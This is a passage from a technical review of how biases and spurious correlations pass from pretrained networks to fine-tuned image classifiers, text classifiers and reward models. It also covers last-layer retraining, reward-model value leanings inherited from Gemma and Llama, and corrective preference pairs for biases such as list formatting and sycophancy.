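For 7 of the 11 attributes, the gender-trained network ended up no more biased than the most biased of the three controls. The exceptions were earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags. Comparing the network with the average control would have been a stricter test and might have found inherited bias in more attributes.

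In a regression over 22 cases, networks inherited more bias when the attribute was more strongly correlated with gender and when it was harder to see than gender. The second result fits the tendency of networks to learn simple features first. The estimates are rough, though, with the effect of correlation put at 2.19 and its 95 percent confidence interval running from 0.53 to 3.85.

Wang and Russakovsky varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 16 images to about 130,000 for the least and most affected of the four attributes, earrings and eye bags. The gender-trained network and the control became equally biased at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. Both networks were still biased because the fine-tuning images had their own correlations with gender. With enough data, both learned the new dataset's bias regardless of their earlier training.

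In another experiment, the researchers changed those correlations directly. They started from MoCo, a network pretrained on images without labels, and fine-tuned it to detect eye bags in sets with equal numbers of women and men. When women made up 20 percent of the faces with eye bags, the gap was −0.46. Raising their share to 30 percent reduced the gap to −0.27, while the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random face with eye bags above one without, stayed at 0.88. At 40 percent, the gap was −0.05 and the AUC fell slightly to 0.85. Reweighting the existing images, an option for developers who cannot collect more, had a smaller effect, with gaps of −0.34 and −0.17 at the same two shares.

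These sets still supported the bias, though less strongly, because eye bags would be unrelated to gender only if the share reached 50 percent. Part of the original gap also came from the fine-tuning data, so the experiment does not isolate the bias from MoCo. It does show that a developer can start from the most accurate pretrained network and control much of the final bias through the fine-tuning data.

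Wang and Russakovsky also studied underrepresentation, where a network does worse on objects that were rare in its pretraining data. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network on 128 photographs of household objects, mostly from richer regions. When 10 percent of the photographs came from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection, the network's accuracy on that collection was 8.4 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for a network pretrained on more diverse data. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20 percent raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7 percent. Supplying missing knowledge in this way may be easier than undoing a learned rule.

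### How far frozen layers explain the difference

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That explanation covers only some of the experiments:

| Experiment | Layers trained | Biased feature in the new data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Last | Absent | Bias survives |
| Yellow square | All | Absent | Less survives |
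| Yellow square | Last | Unrelated to the label | Part of it survives |
| Yellow square | All | Unrelated to the label | Bias removed |
| Dogs with people | Last or all | Absent | Bias survives |
| Age and gender | Last or all | Unrelated to the label, or only women | Bias survives |
| Patterns from ImageNet | Last or all | Absent or rare | Bias survives |
| Gender-trained network | All | Natural correlation | No extra bias in 7 of 11 attributes |

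Freezing explains why the debiased target set failed in one case and worked in the other. It cannot explain why the biases towards people and the fence pattern survived, because they also survived full fine-tuning. In those cases, the feature did not vary in the new data. Wang and Russakovsky's face datasets contained both men and women, so every training run had some examples that could reduce over-reliance on gender.

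Only the age and gender experiment does not fit this pattern, even though its balanced sets varied gender, all the layers could change, and its 10,000 images were more than twice the number at which the inherited bias disappeared for eye bags. Two differences between the studies might explain this. First, Salman and colleagues' network had already learned the age task with gender as a shortcut, while Wang and Russakovsky's had learned gender and then moved to a new attribute. Second, Salman and colleagues trained briefly and list a single setting, whereas Wang and Russakovsky searched over learning rates and weight decay for each task. With 10,000 images, batches of 1,024 and 20 passes, Salman and colleagues' network got only about 200 updates, and the linear example in the previous section showed that a classifier can reach high accuracy long before its spurious weight approaches zero. Neither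 study varied these factors separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

Later work supports the view that fine-tuning data often matter more than the starting model. *From Global to Local* (2025) examined CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. A pretrained model that performed better on lighter-skinned than darker-skinned people did not necessarily show the same gap after adaptation to a new task, such as answering questions about images. The study measured performance gaps between groups rather than reliance on a planted feature, so it neither confirms nor refutes the yellow-square result.

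Retraining all the layers doesn't guarantee that the bias is removed either. *SWiFT* (2025), which proposes fine-tuning selected weights throughout a network, found that full fine-tuning on a balanced dataset gave inconsistent results. Retraining only the last layer generally gave better accuracy and lower bias than the full fine-tuning methods in the comparison, but its accuracy was poor in some cases. The paper attributes the poor accuracy to networks that had not captured the right features well or had not separated them from the biased ones.

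### Deep feature reweighting

The best-known success with contrary data comes from training only the last layer, which is exactly the setting where Salman and colleagues' debiased data failed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their method deep feature reweighting. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the available data in the ordinary way, spurious correlation included.
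2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Build a small balanced set from held-out data, with equal numbers from every combination of label and spurious feature. To do this, keep all the examples in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Run the balanced set through the frozen layers and train a new last layer on the resulting representations. This is ordinary logistic regression, plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes many of them to exactly zero.
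5. Repeat the last step with ten different balanced draws and average the weights.

The method needs labels for the spurious feature only in the held-out data. Group DRO, its strongest competitor at the time, needs them for every training example, because it trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss. Kirichenko and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies, in percent:

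| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

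Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Some loss is unavoidable because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, and the shortcut is useful on that mixture.

The method works because the network has already learned the right features, but its last layer gives them too little weight. One test replaced the background of each photograph, which was the spurious feature, with plain grey. A network trained on birds whose backgrounds matched the label 95 percent of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent on normal test images and 93.7 percent on the grey ones. When the training backgrounds always matched, accuracy was 38.4 percent on normal images and 94 percent on grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5 percent on the grey images.

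These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that retraining only the classifier of an ImageNet network was already known to give a worst-group accuracy of about 88 percent on Waterbirds. Waterbirds therefore favours any method that relies on existing features.

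Kirichenko and colleagues also tested harder cases, using images with a simple picture in the top half, which was the spurious feature, and a more complex one in the bottom half. When the top picture matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, retraining the last layer could recover the right feature with high accuracy. When it matched in all of them, the network got every image in its worst group wrong. Retraining the last layer still worked if the bottom picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but it failed if the bottom picture was a car or a truck, which the network had probably encoded poorly.

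### Why the same step failed for the yellow square

A last layer with weights w ignores a spurious feature only if w·t = 0, where t is the direction in which that feature shifts the representation. If the right feature shifts the representation along a direction c, and w, t and c all have length 1, the layer's strongest possible response to the right feature under this condition is sin θ, where θ is the angle between t and c. The layer can keep the full response at 90 degrees but only half of it at 30 degrees. At zero degrees, it cannot respond to the right feature without also responding to the spurious one. If the spurious feature shifts different images in different directions, w has to be perpendicular to all of them, which restricts w further.

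Deep feature reweighting starts with layers that have learned the same task on a large dataset, so they usually encode features that separate the task's categories well. In the yellow-square experiment, the frozen layers had been trained on ImageNet, and the new last layer had to classify other categories using their features. Some of the useful features may well have responded to the square too. The two studies also used different measures. Worst-group accuracy can be high even if a spurious feature still changes the score, as long as it seldom moves the score across the decision boundary. The attack success rate depends on finding individual images where it does. No experiment in either paper separates these explanations.

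Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found direct signs of entangled features. They first reproduced the Waterbirds result, raising accuracy on waterbirds against land from 72.9 to 92.6 percent. They then turned to a dataset of skin lesion photographs in which nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, show a coloured patch stuck to the skin. To create the balanced data, they pasted patches into malignant images.

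Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 percent. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3 to 77.7 percent, which made them the new worst group. Le and colleagues report the 21-point gain because they define the worst group as the one on which the original network was least accurate. The lowest accuracy in any group rose by about 13 points.

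Le and colleagues also looked at individual neurons in the frozen representation. Some responded to the patch and others to the lesion, and retraining mostly turned off the patch neurons. A third group responded to the lesion when it was alone but switched to the patch when one was present. The new last layer kept some of these neurons, and it could not do much better because it applies a single weight to everything a neuron responds to. This evidence comes from activation maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that drive a neuron, and the researchers acknowledge that such maps can be inaccurate.

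If the last hidden layer has lost or mixed the right features, earlier layers may still hold them. Hameed and colleagues therefore trained the new classifier on features selected from every layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0 to 88.6 percent on CelebA and from 67.3 to 69.7 percent on HAM10000, another set of skin images, but fell from 92.8 to 90.9 percent on Waterbirds. The HAM10000 gain is about the size of the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so the last hidden layer had not lost much.

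### Better data or a better method?

Researchers had also reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the original training set. That would be odd if the contrary examples cause the improvement. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that something in the two-stage procedure itself favoured the right features, but their measurements did not support this.

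They then controlled the balance directly by setting the ratio of minority to majority examples in each stage to values between 0.05 and 1, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training data, and it made the network worse when the held-out set was less balanced. The results were close to those of ordinary training of the whole network at the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The last layer can therefore relearn a bias as readily as it lost it, because the frozen layers still encode the spurious feature.

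Hill and colleagues argue that the apparent exceptions balance the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for instance, uses held-out data with no group labels but weights each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label. With γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one with p = 0.9. A biased network's errors are mostly on examples that contradict its bias, so the weighting brings the groups closer to balance.

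The data used to retrain the last layer also have to be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly worse results when they reused training data for this step, and Hameed and colleagues found that balanced data helped only if the network had never trained on them. This is plausibly because a network can memorise the training examples that contradict its bias. The frozen representation would then already encode the correct label for those examples, so the new last layer would learn little from them about which features to trust.

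Even with some contrary examples, a linear layer may prefer a large spurious feature, because training favours small weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse this preference. They rewrite the size of the weights, which training tends to minimise, as

Σ v_k² / λ_k

where λ_k is the variance of the representation along direction k, and v_k is the classifier's reliance on that direction once every direction has been rescaled to the same variance. Relying on a direction with variance 25 costs only a twenty-fifth as much as relying equally on one with variance 1. Their remedy is whitening, which rescales and rotates the representation so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. It needs no labels for the spurious feature.

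Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that a whitened classifier approaches on simulated data with more noise features than examples. The spurious feature in this data agrees with the label 90 percent of the time and is five times as large as the right one. Their formulas give a weight of about 0.97 on the right feature and 0.004 on the spurious one, so flipping the right feature changes the score by 1.95 and flipping the spurious one changes it by only 0.04. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks, including when added to deep feature reweighting. It can greatly inflate uninformative directions when there are about as many features as examples, so in practice Holstege and colleagues use a smoothed estimate of the variances.

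### Where a shortcut is located

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether a bias is stored in the last layer, as the success of last-layer retraining might suggest. They used four image architectures, each divided into six blocks of layers. For each dataset, they made a clean version, in which the shortcut did not predict the label, and a skewed version, in which it nearly always did. They then trained two networks side by side that shared some blocks. They updated the shared blocks on clean data and the second network's remaining blocks on skewed data, or the other way round. They used the error on clean test images to measure how much each part of the network contributed to the loss of accuracy.

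A ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1 percent when trained on clean Waterbirds data and 18.2 percent when trained on skewed data. Training the last layer on clean data and the layers below it on skewed data removed 67 percent of the extra error, leaving an error rate of about 7.4 percent. Across the architectures and datasets in this comparison, the share of extra error removed ranged from 67 to 88 percent when the shortcuts were most predictive.

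In the reverse experiment, the lower layers were trained on clean data and the last layer on skewed data. The shortcut then caused almost no extra error on Waterbirds and at most 17.5 percent of the usual extra error on CelebA. The last layer can make little use of a shortcut that the lower layers do not encode. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that the shortcut is spread through the network, with earlier blocks mainly encoding the spurious feature and later blocks underusing the correct one.

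The layers that encode the bias also varied. For CelebA, the block just before the last layer did about 60 percent of the encoding in every architecture. For a digit pasted into the corner of CIFAR-10 images, a small vision transformer did most of the encoding in its second and third blocks, while the convolutional networks did it in later layers. A rule about which layers to retrain is therefore unlikely to carry over from one network or dataset to another. All of these tests used images and fairly small networks. The networks also trained on clean and skewed data at the same time, so retraining a finished network could give different figures.

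### Text classifiers

Deep feature reweighting helped less with text than with images. Worst-group accuracy rose by about 9 points on MultiNLI, compared with 41 on CelebA. When the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data, Hill and colleagues found that ordinary training on all the data beat every version of last-layer retraining on MultiNLI. In their controlled tests, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. They explain this by citing earlier evidence that the best mixture for this dataset contains more of the majority groups. Equal group sizes are a sensible default for contrary data, but not always the best choice.

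Fine-tuning data can determine the direction of a classifier's social bias. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tuned the same multilingual language model, mBERT, on different datasets to judge whether Bengali sentences are positive or negative. The classifier consistently favoured sentences expressing a female identity when trained on 4 of the datasets, and sentences expressing a male identity when trained on 13 others. The base model still had some influence, since one trained specifically for Bengali was easier to shift than mBERT.

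Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether social biases in a pretrained language model carry over to classifiers built on it. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that curating the fine-tuning data is more promising, which agrees with Wang and Russakovsky. But simply changing how often words and labels occur together in the fine-tuning data did not work for pretrained models, although a similar change to the CelebA data had nearly halved the bias. Wang and Russakovsky's results were also less regular on photographs of everyday scenes, where signs of gender vary more than in portraits. The same may be true of text, which can reveal a person's group in many ways that a simple count misses.

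*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that debiasing a language model before fine-tuning it on a new task reduced bias in the final classifier. The model was first fine-tuned with a debiasing objective, then given a new classification layer and fine-tuned in full on the new task with no further debiasing. The tasks included detecting hate speech and predicting occupations from short biographies. More of the effect may have carried over than Steed and colleagues found for the mitigation of general social biases because the debiasing objective targeted known biases in related tasks.

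## How much preference data does it take to overwrite what a reward model inherits from its base model?

In the best controlled experiment so far, Christian and colleagues found that about 100,000 preference pairs largely closed the gap between two small reward models that had inherited different values from their base models. Their other results show that this number generalises poorly. A reward model built on a third base model kept its inherited bias after the same training, and published reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed widely. None of these data were chosen to counter the inherited biases, so the experiment measures how fast ordinary preference data dilute them. Pairs chosen to contradict a bias might work much faster.

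### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

The first section described two reward models, trained on the same preference pairs, that gave their highest scores to "Love" and "Freedom". That result came from exhaustive token search, which Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. The researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, then had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma-based models and 128,000 for Llama-based ones. The search covers the whole vocabulary, so nobody has to guess which answers are worth testing. Across ten leading open reward models, the choice of base model explained 27 percent of the variance in how much their rankings differed.

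The 2026 study used two word lists from psychology to turn rankings into a measure of values. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friends", concern relationships. The researchers put 54 versions of the question to ten reward models and compared the median rank of each list. Half of the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

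When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst thing. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something like a value, because a model that just gave certain words high scores would have ranked them highly both times. Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, was 0.40 to 0.43. For normally distributed values, a d of 0.4 means a random draw from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time.

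The Llama-based models favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those of the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary, covering five moral concepts, gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as answers to the positive questions, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed for the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both kinds of question, which looks more like a bias toward certain vocabulary.

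The comparison also can't separate the effects of base model and size, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the six Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues next looked at the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to the same words. They found the same split and reversal in the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests, and in the earlier pretrained versions, so the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model.

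They also compared the language models without a word list, using the implicit reward from the first section. If one model gives a token probability p and another gives it q, this reward is log(q/p), up to a scale and a constant. The raw ratio is dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million has a log ratio of 13.8 but a score of only 0.000007. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 has a log ratio of 1.6 and a score of 0.48. To check the score, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and those ten words had the highest scores.

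Among the about 85,500 tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score in the comparison from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so size alone cannot explain the split among the reward models. The gap between the two words mostly grew as the models got larger.

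None of this explains why Gemma and Llama differ. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of social stereotypes, offers a plausible mechanism. The small open model OLMo 2 1B acquired most of its stereotyped preferences in the first 7 percent of pretraining, and those preferences were stronger when the stereotyped words appeared together more often in its training text. A preference for "Love" or "Freedom" could have a similar origin, but nobody has checked this for Gemma or Llama.

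### From 13,000 to 106,000 pairs

For the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same data and settings for both, with the Bradley-Terry loss, batches of 16 pairs and two passes over the data. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For data, they used either the full Skywork collection of about 77,000 pairs or samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a larger collection called Unified Feedback.

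They saved the models every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each checkpoint. In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

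The ranks of both word lists settled about a third of the way through the 9,578 steps, and the gap stopped closing. One pass over the data took roughly 4,800 steps, so the models had not yet seen every preference pair once, and the second pass made little difference. The rest of the vocabulary settled at about the same time, with nearly nine in ten pairs of tokens in their final order by step 4,000. Either saturation or a learning rate that falls during training would produce this curve.

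The final gaps were as follows:

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Training | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 13,000 to 53,000 | Standard | Open |
| Gemma and Llama | 77,000 | Standard | Narrower, but open |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 | Standard | Largely closed |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Standard | Open |
| Gemma and Llama | Over 630,000 | With a regulariser | Wide |

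The source of the data mattered little, and Christian and colleagues conclude that mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama takes about 100,000 preference pairs or more. That figure is uncertain because the gap seemed to stop closing after roughly 50,000 pairs in the Skywork run, yet a run with 106,000 pairs nearly closed it. Each point in the comparison is a single trained model, so ordinary variation between runs could explain part of this discrepancy. Models trained on larger datasets also trained for more steps, from about 1,600 for the smallest dataset to 13,000 for the largest.

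The Qwen result is a stronger reason to doubt any general threshold. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and their preference did not weaken during the Skywork run. If anything, it grew. The researchers call this part exploratory, but it suggests that the amount of data needed depends heavily on the base model.

All of these runs used LoRA. Training every weight might overwrite more of the base model, as full fine-tuning did for the yellow square in the previous section.

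### A regulariser that may protect the leaning

The reward models trained on over 630,000 pairs came from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Developers normally discard the base model's language-model head, the layer that turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and put a reward head in its place. Yang and colleagues kept both heads on the same hidden states and trained them together:

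loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss

In the version that worked best, the text loss penalises the model for giving the chosen answer a low probability, so the hidden states must remain useful for generating text while they learn to support a score. Yang and colleagues wanted this because a randomly initialised reward head can distort the features that the base model learned in pretraining. With 400,000 training pairs, the method raised accuracy on an unfamiliar benchmark from 73.4 to 79.8 percent, but on familiar data only from 72.1 to 73.2 percent.

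This could preserve an inherited leaning. The difference between Gemma and Llama shows up in their next-token probabilities, which the language-model head computes from these same hidden states. A network that must keep predicting text would tend to keep the features that produce those probabilities.

There are also reasons to doubt this explanation. A reward head can ignore a feature that the hidden states encode, and the text loss trains the model to predict the answers annotators chose, not to keep the base model's own preferences. Christian and colleagues say only that the explanation is conceivable. They did not compare these models with one trained on the same 630,000 pairs without the regulariser. The models also had a final stage of ordinary training on Skywork data, which did not close the gap either. The regulariser may be responsible for the remaining gap, or the quantity of data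 may matter less than the smaller runs suggest.

If the regulariser is responsible, developers face a trade-off. Yang and colleagues expected it to prevent overfitting to spurious features in the preference data, so it could weaken the biases a reward model learns from its preference pairs while protecting those it inherits from its base model.

### Single words and full answers

Preference datasets consist mostly of full answers, so one-word replies are unlike almost all of a reward model's training examples. Preference training may therefore change the scores of one-word replies less than those of ordinary answers. In the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues, however, a search for high-scoring sequences of several tokens gave qualitatively similar results to the single-token search, which is some evidence that the findings aren't limited to one-word replies.

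Better evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, which compared their scores on full-length answers from several language models. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers separated the models by training data. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of open models, also favored Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork data did. These results show that inheritance affects how reward models score answers of normal length, although a preference for a base model's style differs from a preference for agency.

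The controlled runs also used only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Since the gap between the base models grew with model size, larger reward models may well need more data. The elasticity account described earlier also suggests this.

### The same persistence in chatbots

Around the same time, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in policies. They asked models what a person would say in awkward situations, such as when giving an opinion on a friend's disappointing cake. They used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to have the right mix of the two. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two preference datasets with two algorithms, eight combinations in all.

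The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Each model shifted as expected, with more weight on information after training on the dataset that emphasised truthfulness. But the Qwen models kept a higher weight on information than the Llama models throughout, and the two profiles did not converge. The one exception was the mix that a speaker wants to project, which reached about the same value in all four combinations under reinforcement learning.

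Every reinforcement learning run in that study used the same reward model, so the remaining differences must come from the policies' starting points. A policy can therefore inherit a leaning even if its reward model adds none. But each run made only one pass over the data, and longer training might have brought the policies closer together.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of the base model from those of the fine-tuning data by fine-tuning two language models, each on its own instruction dataset and, separately, on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question, and found that the models' biases grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. Yahia and colleagues likewise found that overall stereotype scores stayed stable through all the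 later stages of training, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining. Their results don't establish that, because their study tracked ordinary training stages whose data were not designed to counter stereotypes.

### Dilution and correction

Every experiment so far in this section used general-purpose data. Most of the preference pairs in such data probably don't bear on the bias, because neither answer has much to do with freedom or family, or both do equally. If one pair in a hundred does bear on it, a dataset of 100,000 pairs contains only 1,000 relevant pairs, and some of those may support the bias. This may partly explain why a few thousand images were enough in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments, where the photographs included both women and men.

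Dilution also has no clear target. The gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based models measures only how much they differ from each other, so it could close while both still favour communion more than people do.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions language models took on topics such as immigration while training them on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. The average probability of a supportive answer on immigration rose by 0.02 to 0.18, depending on the algorithm. An earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, had raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38 in one Llama model. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so comparing them teaches the model little about values. When they built pairs whose answers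 took different positions, preference training did change the models' values. The changes from UltraFeedback were not always small, however, and one algorithm raised support for climate action by 0.27.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing how much correction different doses of counter-evidence produce, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. They first fine-tuned eleven copies of a Llama model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, producing models whose answers ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. They then trained each copy again on mixtures from 0 to 100 percent Democratic.

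A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed the partisan preference, whatever a model's starting point. All eleven models became neutral when the new mixture was between 40 and 60 percent Democratic. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), however, balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan model became neutral only when a clear majority of the new data favoured the other party.

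That seems to contradict the earlier claim that balanced pairs favour dropping a bias, but the DPO formula explains most of it. DPO's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), and the reference model π_ref is usually the checkpoint from which training starts. Balanced pairs favour equal scores for the two answers. In an ordinary reward model, equal scores mean that the bias has gone. In DPO, they mean that π/π_ref is the same for both answers, so the policy keeps the odds it started with. If the reference model gives the Republican answer nine times as often as the Democratic one, the loss is lowest at even odds only when the share of pairs favouring the Democratic answer is

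share = 9^β / (1 + 9^β)

The required share is 55 percent when β = 0.1 and 75 percent when β = 0.5. Actual training stops short of the optimum, so the share it requires may differ.

DPO's resistance to balanced data therefore should not carry over to a separate reward model, where balanced pairs push the scores themselves together, but no one has run Liu and colleagues' experiment on such a model. The starting preferences in that experiment also came from recent fine-tuning, and preferences from pretraining could be harder to remove. Even a reward model with no preference would not make the policy neutral, because equal rewards leave the reference model's odds unchanged.

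## Do corrective examples teach a reward model to drop a bias?

Corrective examples can weaken some biases, and seem to require far less data than ordinary preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 500 to 1,000 corrective examples per bias, about a hundredth of the ordinary data that nearly closed the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models. The comparison is loose because the biases differ. Bharadwaj's reward models moved clearly closer to human judgement on jargon and vagueness. The improvement on length was too small to be sure of, and on list formatting and sycophancy the models moved, if anything, further from human judgement.

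### How a slight preference becomes a bias

As the first section reported, the annotators of the Skywork pairs leaned only modestly towards lists (65.5 percent) and jargon (54.4 percent). If the answers differed in nothing else, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest with a score bonus of log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 for a list and 0.18 for jargon. These bonuses are small, but a comparison depends only on which score is higher. A weak tendency among annotators can therefore lead the model to choose the answer with jargon every time two answers have equal merit, whether the bonus is 0.18 or 5.

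Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for this exaggeration in pairs of answers that GPT-4o had rewritten to contain more or less of a feature. They correlated the difference in the feature within each pair with which answer was preferred. Averaged over five features (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so the model favored the features while people leaned slightly against them. Part of this gap may come from the test, because rewriting makes a feature more conspicuous than it is in natural answers. People favored jargon less and lists much more in the rewritten pairs than annotators had in the training data.

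In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a bias to see how little data it takes. They removed answers with bold text or lists from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had a list, and it favoured the list in 51 percent of them. They then added training pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.14 percent of the data, or about 100 pairs at most, the preference for lists rose to 71.5 percent. At 0.7 percent of the data, the preference reached 77.5 percent, and doubling that share added only two percentage points.

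So few pairs probably had such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differed only in whether they used a list. The model could lower its loss on these pairs only by rewarding lists, and nothing in the filtered data counteracted that. By the same reasoning, a few hundred pairs with the opposite preference might remove much of a bias, though they would have less effect if the model also kept training on the data that caused it.

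A simpler remedy is to filter the data. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues deleted every training pair in which an answer used bold or lists. The reward model's preference for bold fell from 89 to 49 percent and its preference for lists from 92.5 to 52.5 percent. But this removed 57 percent of the pairs, and the model became less accurate on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. On the benchmark's harder chat questions, accuracy fell from 71.4 to 64.4 percent. In the first experiment, a chatbot trained with the filtered reward model still used more bold and more lists than it had before training. This may be partly because that reward model still favoured bold in 57.5 percent of pairs.

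### Pairs built to contradict a bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their corrective pairs from Skywork data, using GPT-4o to add the unwanted feature to the rejected answer. For lists and jargon, they mixed in 250 examples from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with users' votes, to keep the new data from differing too much from ordinary answers. They then used LoRA to fine-tune four reward models, all previously trained on Skywork data, for three passes.

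Average miscalibration (disagreement with people) fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average distance between the models' skew rate and the human one fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The averages hide large differences between the features:

| Feature | Corrective pairs | Change in skew rate (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
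| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell, but it would have risen without the improvements on vagueness and jargon. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent on lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent on sycophancy. The intervals for the changes on length, sycophancy and lists all include zero, so the data do not establish that miscalibration rose or fell on any of the three. The calculation treats the results before and after training as independent samples, although they concern the same pairs. A paired analysis might have given narrower intervals.

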